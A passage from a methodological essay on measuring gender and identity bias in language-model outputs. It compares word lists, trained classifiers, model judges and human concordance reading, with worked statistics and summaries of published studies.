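| Classifier from the 2023 study of Kelly's and Joseph's letters | 66.49% |
| BERT, trained on the new sentences | 91.69% |

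Wan and Chang conclude that word matching falls far short of what is needed. It certainly failed on their test, where its accuracy was 46.65 per cent. A method that called every sentence communal would have scored the same, because 174 of the 373 test sentences were communal and the other 199 were agentic.

The paper's other scores confirm that this is what happened. An F1 score combines precision and recall for each label. If the method labels everything communal, its precision for "communal" is 174/373 and its recall is 1, so

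$$F1_{\text{communal}} = \frac{2 \times 174}{373 + 174} \approx 0.6362, \qquad F1_{\text{agentic}} = 0$$

The plain average of the two scores is 0.3181. Weighting each label by its number of sentences gives 0.6362 × 174/373 ≈ 0.2968. Wan and Chang report the same values, 31.81 and 29.68 per cent. With 174 correct answers, no other set of labels gives both averages.

This is probably because the program found no listed words in most sentences, or equal numbers of both kinds, and defaulted to "communal". The paper gives an example of two biographies in which word matching finds no agentic or communal words. If every sentence was a tie and the default had been "agentic", the same list would have scored 199/373, or 53.35 per cent. That is the score for calling every sentence agentic, and it is slightly higher than the sentiment classifier's.

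So the comparison provides evidence about missed expressions but very little about wrong hits, because ambiguous words cannot cause errors when the list finds nothing decisive. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, researchers would need test sentences that all contain a listed word, some with the target meaning and some without it, such as "her support for beginners" and "her support for the motion".

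### How good is the LABE classifier?

The classifier's score of 91.69 per cent also calls for some caution, because ChatGPT wrote the sentences. Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and asked ChatGPT to rephrase each one twice, once to sound "more achievement-oriented" and once to sound "more social or service-oriented". Two people then labelled the results, and the final label was usually the majority among their two labels and the style ChatGPT had been asked to use. A sentence written to sound agentic is easier to recognise than an ordinary one, and the classifier may have learned phrases that ChatGPT often uses for each style.

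Real letters also contain many sentences that are neither agentic nor communal. The human labellers could choose "neutral", but the final collection has only the other two labels. Of the four sentences about the mathematics teacher, the classifier would probably label "Her patience was admirable" communal and "Her proofs were admirable" agentic, which improves on every kind of count in the table. But it would also have to label "Her slides were available online" either agentic or communal. It might well label "She was never available after class" communal because of the topic, although the sentence describes the lack of a communal quality.

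Wan and colleagues had used the 2023 classifier to confirm that ChatGPT and Alpaca wrote more agentic sentences about men. The classifier labeled only two-thirds of the new test sentences correctly, so that confirmation was weaker than it seemed, though it may have been more accurate on the letters it was meant for.

Using LABE, Wan and Chang found a difference in the same direction in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. For each group of texts, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In reference letters, the result was 9 to 11 points higher for men. Since the two percentages add up to 100, the share of agentic sentences was about 5 points higher.

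Wan and Chang also conclude that language models are more biased than human writers. For reviews of professors, the difference was 1.86 points in human texts and between 6.57 and 11.51 in the models' texts. But for biographies, the difference was smaller in the texts of two of the three models than in the human texts. The "human" reference letters came from a language model, because the researchers could not find a large public collection of real ones.

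### Language models as judges

A language model judge receives a text with written instructions and returns a label, a score or an explanation. It needs no training examples, and it can use any categories the researcher can describe. For the four sentences, the researcher could ask the judge whether each presents the teacher as supportive, unsupportive or neither. A strong current model should have little trouble with this.

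A judge can also read the whole letter. On its own, "Her patience was admirable" suggests kindness to slow learners, but in a paragraph about her research it might refer to years of work on one theorem. A classifier given only single sentences cannot distinguish the two meanings.

Some sentences are biased because of how they contrast people, not because of any one word. Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, had GPT-3.5 write sentences with different degrees of gender bias. In one, a man enters an office confidently while a woman hesitates at the door, unsure if she is in the right place. The sentence has no insulting words for a list to find. Twenty raters saw 1,000 sentences in groups of four and picked the most and least biased in each. Scores calculated from two random halves of the judgements had a correlation of 0.86. People can therefore rank such sentences fairly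 consistently, at least within a group of colleagues at one research laboratory, and researchers can test an automatic judge against these rankings.

Developers use judges to test their own products. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a study of whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name. The researchers took real requests and generated one answer for a user called John and another for a user called Amanda. GPT-4o then compared the two answers for harmful stereotypes, without being told which name went with which answer. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, the 2025 conference paper on this work, covers six models, 66 kinds of task, two genders, four races and millions of interactions. Human readers could not have reviewed that many interactions, and letting them read users' chats would have raised privacy problems.

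To check the judge, OpenAI had people rate a set of public chats that the judge had also rated. People and the judge agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on gender. They agreed less often on racial and ethnic stereotypes, and the company says further work is needed.

Agreement of 90 per cent is hard to interpret when stereotypes are rare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the highest rate of gender bias was 2 per cent, for stories written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. If 2 per cent of a sample contained stereotypes, a judge that never found any would agree with people 98 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent figure means much more if the public chats included many stereotypes.

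For ethnic bias, the rates were between 0.1 and 1 per cent. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless cases would then produce one to ten times as many false alarms as real findings. Researchers can measure false alarms by giving the judge two answers written for the same name, because any difference it attributes to the name must be a mistake.

A company that tests its own model also chooses the criteria. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that in 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts, using criteria based on its own rulebook for how models should behave. The results may be accurate, but an outsider who disagrees with the criteria would have to build a different test.

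### Small changes that affect a judge

The study of word senses shows how much a model's answers can depend on the details of a test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.8 per cent with a short prompt and 94.2 per cent with a longer one that included the neighbouring sentences and synonyms for each sense. When Philippov and colleagues listed the senses in random order instead of putting common ones first, the accuracy of five models hardly changed, but each model changed its answer for between 3 and 6 per cent of the words. Some of these answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the test without changing the order.

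Such changes are minor for the study's purpose, but they could matter in a bias audit if the groups differ by only a few points. The audit should therefore use one fixed prompt for all texts and report whether a second prompt gives the same result.

A judge may also refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 of the 4,861 items, 289 of them from two documents. Philippov and colleagues used another model to judge the blocked items. In an audit of texts about race or sexuality, refusals could easily be more common for some groups than for others, and leaving out the refused texts would change the comparison.

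### The case for lists

Many of the faults described so far were found because anyone can read a word list. Nozza and colleagues could see that the Italian lexicon had no feminine form of *buffone*, and Loughran and McDonald could see that "mine" counted as negative. A reader who disagrees with an entry can delete it and run the count again. LABE's classifier can't be inspected and corrected this way, because nobody can look through its 109 million parameters and find the one that makes it classify "committed" as communal.

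Word counts are also easy to repeat, but scores from a model judge may become impossible to reproduce if a company changes or withdraws the model. Philippov and colleagues limited this problem by recording the exact model version and date, never editing a prompt after use, and publishing every raw answer. Others can then check how the scores follow from the answers, but not why the model gave those answers. An open model with fixed weights is a reasonable compromise, especially since the best open models are now only a few points behind closed ones on tasks like sense tagging.

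However, a repeatable score can still be wrong, and a simple word list is not necessarily neutral. Earlier inventories classed "confident" as masculine and "loyal" as feminine, but the crowd workers who rated words for Cryan and colleagues gave both words the opposite label. The choice of list can therefore determine a result, though readers can at least see which list the researcher used.

A trained classifier or a judge may also share the bias it is supposed to measure. In the articles that participants supplied to Cryan and colleagues, "gay" and "makeup" were among the words most typical of men who contradicted stereotypes. A classifier that learns this works as intended, because its purpose is to recognise common stereotypes. But if someone reused it to measure whether a text presents a man as a leader, it might score a text about a gay executive lower than one about a straight executive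 with the same career. The toxicity classifier Perspective had a fault of this kind, as it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed the writer's race.

Wan and Chang's data included each biography sentence in both an agentic and a communal version, so the classifier had little opportunity to learn that "she" goes with "communal". This does not remove associations BERT had learned before it was trained on these sentences, and the paper does not report a test for them.

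### Swapping names to test the measure

Researchers can test a classifier or judge by changing the names and pronouns in finished texts and scoring them again. The words that describe the person stay the same, so if the score changes, the classifier or judge is reacting to gender. OpenAI's study also changed names, but to test the chatbot's answers.

The swap also shows how much of a measured difference comes from the instrument. Let $J(M,m)$ be a judge's average score for letters written about men, and $J(W,f)$ its average for letters written about women. Let $J(W,m)$ be its average for the women's letters after the researcher has given them male names and pronouns. Then

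$$J(M,m) - J(W,f) = \big[J(M,m) - J(W,m)\big] + \big[J(W,m) - J(W,f)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two sets of letters that both appear to be about men, so the difference comes from the wording. The second compares the same letters with only the apparent gender changed. Suppose the men's letters average 7.0 for leadership, the women's letters average 6.0, and the women's letters with male names average 6.4. Then 0.6 points of the gap come from the wording and 0.4 from the judge. Putting female names in the men's letters instead might divide the gap differently, so it is better to do both swaps.

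A word list passes this test automatically if it contains no names, pronouns or other gendered words. This is an advantage over a judge, but the list passes because it ignores the rest of the sentence, which is also why it counts "supportive" the same way in "supportive colleagues" and "supportive mattresses".

Replacing "she" with "he" in a sentence about maternity leave or a women's football team makes the text odd, and the judge may react to that. The swap test also cannot detect a judge that undervalues caring behaviour in everyone. Such a judge would give a letter the same score under either name, but it would give women lower scores if the letters about them mentioned care more often.

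A judge that scores Mary below John for the same words may be accurate if the aim is to predict how human readers would react, because some readers would do the same. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether the judge should measure the wording or predict readers' reactions.

When researchers swap the gender in sentences to test a classifier, they can compare the number of labels that change directly with the gender gap they measured. Suppose they swap the gender in 500 sentences about men, and 20 labels change from agentic to communal while five change the other way. The share of sentences labeled agentic falls by 3 points, although the descriptions are the same. In human-written reviews of professors, Wan and Chang found that the shares for men and women differed by only about 0.9 points, so a classifier with this fault could have produced that difference by itself.

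## What human reading adds and how to do it well

Researchers usually check a classifier or a model judge against people's reading of the same texts. People can also do contextual reading, in which they read each occurrence of a listed word in its sentence and record what it conveys, following rules they wrote beforehand.

Contextual reading covers every occurrence of a word or a random sample of them, so striking sentences get no extra weight. A researcher who instead quotes three letters that call women "supportive" has shown that such letters exist, but not how common they are or whether just as many letters call men "supportive". Huang's reading covered every use of "admirable" and "available" in the engineering evaluations.

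### Counting and reading in corpus linguistics

The method comes from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large electronic collections of text, called corpora. Its basic tool is the concordance, which lists each occurrence of a word or phrase on its own line, with some of the text on either side. Sorting the lines by the word that follows the search term groups repeated phrases, and a researcher can expand an unclear line, up to the full text if necessary.

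Linguists also look for collocates, words that occur near each other more often than they would by chance, usually within five words on either side. Collocates help researchers decide what to read. If "environment" were a collocate of "supportive" in a set of reference letters, many occurrences of "supportive" would probably describe workplaces, and reading the concordance would show how many.

In *A useful methodological synergy?* (2008), Baker, Gabrielatos and colleagues combined these tools with critical discourse analysis, which studies how texts express power and prejudice, often by reading a few of them closely. Linguists call such combinations corpus-assisted discourse studies. Close readers may pick texts because they are unusual, and a few texts cannot show which ways of writing are common. Counts can show this, but not what the wording means in context. Baker and colleagues also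 mention the linguist Geoffrey Leech's "principle of total accountability", which requires researchers to account for every instance of what they are studying, including inconvenient ones.

### "Pose as" in British newspapers

Baker and colleagues used a corpus of 140 million words from articles about refugees, asylum seekers, immigrants and migrants, published in 15 British newspapers and their Sunday editions between 1996 and 2005. The study examines, among other things, the phrase "pose as", which tabloids used in connection with these groups eight times as often as broadsheets did.

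A word list would score the phrase as hostile because it suggests deceit. Baker and colleagues instead read the concordance lines, and whole articles where necessary. They recorded who was posing as what, for what purpose, and what attitude the article expressed. The table shows each main use as a share of all uses of the phrase about these groups.

| Use of "pose as" | Tabloids | Broadsheets |
|---|---|---|
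| Criminals, terrorists or others pose as refugees, and the article accepts this as fact | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Criminals, terrorists or others pose as refugees, according to someone whom the article challenges | 0% | 11.5% |
| Police or reporters pose as migrants to show that the system is too lax | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| Reporters pose as migrants, and the article criticises the system as too strict | 0% | 11.5% |
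| Migrants pose as nurses, students, tourists and so on | 23.4% | 0% |

"Pose as" means "pretend to be" in every row, so a list with numbered senses could not separate these uses. Knowing who posed would not be enough either, since reporters who posed as migrants appeared in articles with opposite attitudes. One article in *The Times* blamed the immigration system for forcing some people to pose as "bogus" asylum seekers.

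The attitude was negative in 98.1 per cent of the tabloid uses and 75.6 per cent of the broadsheet uses. Multiplying the original ratio of 8 by the ratio of these shares gives about 10, so the count slightly understated how much more often tabloids used the phrase with hostility. Reading the uses also showed that most of the broadsheet ones were negative, which counts alone could not have shown.

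Baker and colleagues report that the difference between tabloids and broadsheets was not statistically significant for negative uses but was for positive uses. This is odd, because any use that is not negative must be positive or neutral, so the two comparisons are nearly the same. The percentages fit totals of about 107 uses in tabloids and 78 in broadsheets. With those totals, an ordinary comparison of the shares leaves little doubt that tabloids were negative more often.

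The rest of the study shows what each method can miss. The researchers who read a small selection of articles concluded that positive references to these groups were almost non-existent, but the concordances showed a few in broadsheets. It took close reading to notice that a *Guardian* article criticising the Conservative leader's views on asylum also treated lower numbers of asylum seekers as an achievement. The article defended the Labour government by pointing out that it had introduced "coercive controls" and cut asylum applications by two-thirds.

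### Steps for a bias study

Researchers can adapt this approach to texts by language models, with some extra safeguards against seeing what they expect to see.

1. Choose the words before comparing the groups. Researchers who choose them afterwards should correct for the number of words they compared, or repeat the count on newly generated texts.
2. Draw the same number of occurrences at random from each group. Reading the first 50 could mislead if, for example, the file starts with all the letters for nurses.
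3. Hide names, pronouns and other signs of the group, and shuffle the two sets together. Otherwise a coder may see kindness in a sentence about a woman and leadership in the same sentence about a man.
4. Record separately what the word describes, which quality it refers to, and whether the remark is approving or critical. Other researchers can then apply a different target meaning without reading everything again. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, makes a related point, arguing that a single bias score cannot distinguish insults from stereotypes or from underrepresentation.
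5. Have two people code every occurrence separately, and report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences.
6. Multiply each group's count by the share of its sampled occurrences that had the target meaning, and report the margin of error.

Hiding the group from readers is difficult because a text can reveal it even without identity terms. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) randomly sampled 204 texts from each of two models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Half came from prompts about queer people, such as a gay man or a trans woman, and half from prompts about people who were not queer or whose identity was unspecified. They removed all identity terms and asked three people to rate each text from "definitely non-queer" to "definitely queer". They estimate that 38 per cent of Gemma's texts about queer people and 74 per cent of Llama's still clearly revealed the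 identity.

Ghosal and colleagues present this as their finding. The prompts concerned everyday matters such as holidays and jobs, yet the models kept writing about identity when the person was queer. The exact percentages are less certain, because the calculation assumes that people guess at random when a text contains no clue, and it counts the middle of the rating scale as "queer". The study also suggests that removing the obvious words may not be enough to blind coders. Asking coders to guess the group after they have coded each sentence would show how well the blinding worked.

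### An example from start to finish

Suppose a model writes 5,000 reference letters for women and 5,000 for men from matched prompts, and the letters are equally long. Researchers want to know whether the model describes women as helpful to colleagues more often than men. They choose the word "supportive" in advance and count 4,000 occurrences in the letters for women and 2,500 in those for men, a ratio of 1.6.

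They draw 50 occurrences from each set, change every name to Alex and remove the pronouns. Two coders then label the 100 sentences, including these four:

| Sentence | What the word describes | Quality | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alex was a supportive mentor to new staff." | Alex | Helping others | Approving |
| "Alex thrived in our supportive team." | The team | Helping others | Approving |
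| "Alex was supportive of the merger." | Alex | Agreeing with a plan | Neutral |
| "Alex could be more supportive of trainees." | Alex | Helping others | Critical |

Only the sentence about the mentor has the target meaning. The coders agree on 86 of the 100 sentences. They both find the target meaning in 58 and both find it absent in 28. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because one coder says yes 66 times and the other 64 times. If they had given those numbers of answers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.66 × 0.64 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 0.545 of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

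$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A value of 0.69 is respectable for this kind of judgement, though the usual labels for such values, like "moderate" and "substantial", are arbitrary.

After discussing the other 14 sentences, the coders settle on 28 of 50 for women and 35 of 50 for men.

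| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences counted | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1.60 |
| Share with the target meaning | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Estimated relevant occurrences | 2,240 | 1,750 | 1.28 |

The corrected ratio is 1.28, so about half of the apparent difference has gone. However, each share comes from only 50 sentences. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is

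$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a share of one half and a sample of 50, this is 0.139, or about 14 percentage points either way. For the corrected ratio, a standard method is to divide and multiply the estimate by

$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_W}{n\,p_W}+\frac{1-p_M}{n\,p_M}}\right)$$

where $p_W$ and $p_M$ are the shares for women and men. The factor here is about 1.36, which gives a range from 0.94 to 1.74. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, and also 1.6, which would mean that the original count was right. The reading has settled very little.

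Halving the margin takes four times as many sentences. If the coders read 200 from each group and the shares stay the same, the margin for a share near one half falls to about 7 points and the range for the ratio becomes 1.10 to 1.49. The researchers can then conclude that the model presents women as supportive more often than men, but by less than the count suggests. This range covers only the uncertainty from reading a sample, so a full analysis would also allow for chance variation in the letters.

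### Checking, correcting and discovering

Researchers who want to check a score rather than correct it can sometimes read only the group with the higher count, because the share of its occurrences that have the target meaning sets a minimum for the true ratio. If that share were 90 per cent in the letters for women, the true ratio would be at least 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44, and the coders could establish a difference without reading the letters for men. With a share of 56 per cent, the minimum is 0.90, which is below 1, so the coders have to read both groups.

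Reading can also reveal patterns that no word list contains, and recent studies of language models have mainly used it this way. The sample doesn't have to be random, because the aim is to find a hypothesis. But researchers then can't say how common the pattern is until they have looked for it in new texts.

For *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (2025), Raffini, Macori and colleagues read 15 stories by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and filled in a form about the characters. About three-quarters of the main characters were female, but every villain was male, and male heroes had only male helpers. A list of adjectives could not have found these patterns, because they concern who plays which part. Fifteen stories from one prompt are a very small sample, and the number of independent stories may be even smaller, because Gemini named its protagonist Elara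 every time.

A program can help readers choose what to read from a large collection by grouping similar texts. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering Discourses*, had Llama 3.2-3B write 2,100 short stories in Portuguese about Black and white women, and a program found three main groups. One group contained only stories about Black women, while 98 per cent of the stories in another were about white women. The researchers read the three most typical and three least typical stories in each group. Those from the first group were legends about queens, healers and priestesses with magical powers, while those from the mostly white group were about self-discovery and art.

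These heroines are strong, wise and courageous, so a sentiment score would not reveal any problem with how they are portrayed. The selection rule also prevented the researchers from picking stories that suited their argument. But while the 98 per cent figure describes the whole group, the account of its themes comes from six stories. Bonil and colleagues would have needed a random sample to say how many of the stories about Black women involved magic.

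In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) use phrase counts to select passages for experts to read. They had Llama 3.3 write pairs of Spanish stories that differed in one detail, such as whether Ana, who has a work meeting, is blind or wears glasses. A program scored each phrase by how much more common it was in the stories about disabled people, then ranked three-sentence passages by their total scores. It gave the highest score to phrases that occurred in only one set of stories, whereas Huang's filter discarded such words. In one high-scoring passage, Ana overcomes obstacles through determination and becomes an inspiration to many. Disabled critics have long objected to such stories, even though each word in them is positive.

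The program groups phrases that share the same main words, so it treats "adequate determination" and "adequate and the determination" as equivalent. Desimone and Alonso Alemany acknowledge that this can combine different meanings, a problem that word lists also have. Experts would notice such errors when reading the passages, but the errors would go unnoticed in a study that never returned to the sentences. For example, *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found the words that distinguished models' descriptions of disabled people from disabled people's own, and then used GPT-4o-mini to sort those words into themes. The themes may be sensible, but GPT-4o-mini sorted the words without the sentences that would show what each one meant.

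Exploratory work can also use random selection. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined ten randomly chosen interviews from each set of model-written interviews. Single-parent homes, poverty and violence came up often. Ten interviews per set are too few for precise percentages, but choosing them at random rules out the objection that the researchers picked only the worst ones.

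### Objections to reading

People most often criticise contextual reading for being subjective. *We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being* (Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes, 2025) examines 52 descriptions of people with dementia by the writing tool Sudowrite, which called both men and women "weak" and "frail". In the researchers' reading, frailty in men was a loss of strength, while descriptions of frail women focused more on lost beauty. Another reader might classify the passages differently. The researchers also found 12 instances that likened women to children and seven that likened men to children. If either sex were equally likely in each instance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36 per cent of the time.

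Putland and colleagues accept that such decisions are "inevitably subjective". To try to limit the problem, two of them analysed 12 of the texts separately and then compared their themes. They also resisted some tempting interpretations. When a man with dementia said that he tasted like a wicked witch, they could have read it as an attack on his masculinity, but they left it out because the passage was mostly nonsense and they had found nothing similar elsewhere.

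A word list is subjective too, since somebody had to decide that "warm" is communal. Whoever compiles the list makes that decision once, without seeing the sentences in which the word appears, while a human coder makes it for each sentence and leaves a record that others can dispute. Agreement between coders shows that the result does not depend on one person's impressions, but they can still be wrong, because two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

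A more practical objection is that human reading takes time. FAU's *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best* (2024), a post from a German university, notes that researchers may read hundreds of lines before discovering that they aren't useful. But if two coders each read the 400 sentences in the larger version of the example, at 30 seconds per sentence, checking one word would take under seven hours of work in total. Doing the same for 20 words would take more than 130 hours, so it makes sense to start with the words that contribute most to the score. Larger efforts are feasible, however. For *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), the researchers reviewed 1,200 stories themselves.

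Researchers can use a model judge to code many more sentences once they have compared it with human coders. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a human–robot interaction study, found that a model's themes partly matched those of human analysts, but that the disagreements were systematic and often concerned lived experience and social meaning. The study tested only one model, and others may behave differently, so researchers should compare their own judge with human coders, separately for each group.

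Even researchers who read carefully have to choose which sentences to quote, and their choice can mislead. Baker and colleagues cite a warning that analysts may single out texts because they are untypical. Publishing all the coded sentences solves most of this problem, since anyone can then check whether the quoted ones are representative. Researchers can also pick the quoted examples at random from each category and state how many other sentences it contains, so that the paper shows how common each kind is.

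Finally, careful coders may still disagree because they hold different views. One coder may think that "Alex kept the team together" describes a leader and another that it describes a carer, and no rule can show that either is wrong. Discussing such sentences until everyone agrees, or taking a majority vote, hides the disagreement.

It is better to calculate the score from each coder's original labels as well. Suppose, in the example, one coder found the target meaning in 31 sentences about women and 35 about men, and the other in 27 and 37. The corrected ratios would be 1.42 and 1.17, so the difference would be in the same direction for both coders. If one ratio had been above 1 and the other below it, the researchers would have to report that the direction of the difference depended on the coder.

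This also makes it important to say who the coders were. Ghosal and colleagues recruited raters who described themselves as LGBTQ+, and other raters might have missed some of the signs these raters recognised. Putland and colleagues note that they do not have dementia. People with dementia might judge the descriptions differently, and a study of how the texts affect them would also need to include their readings.
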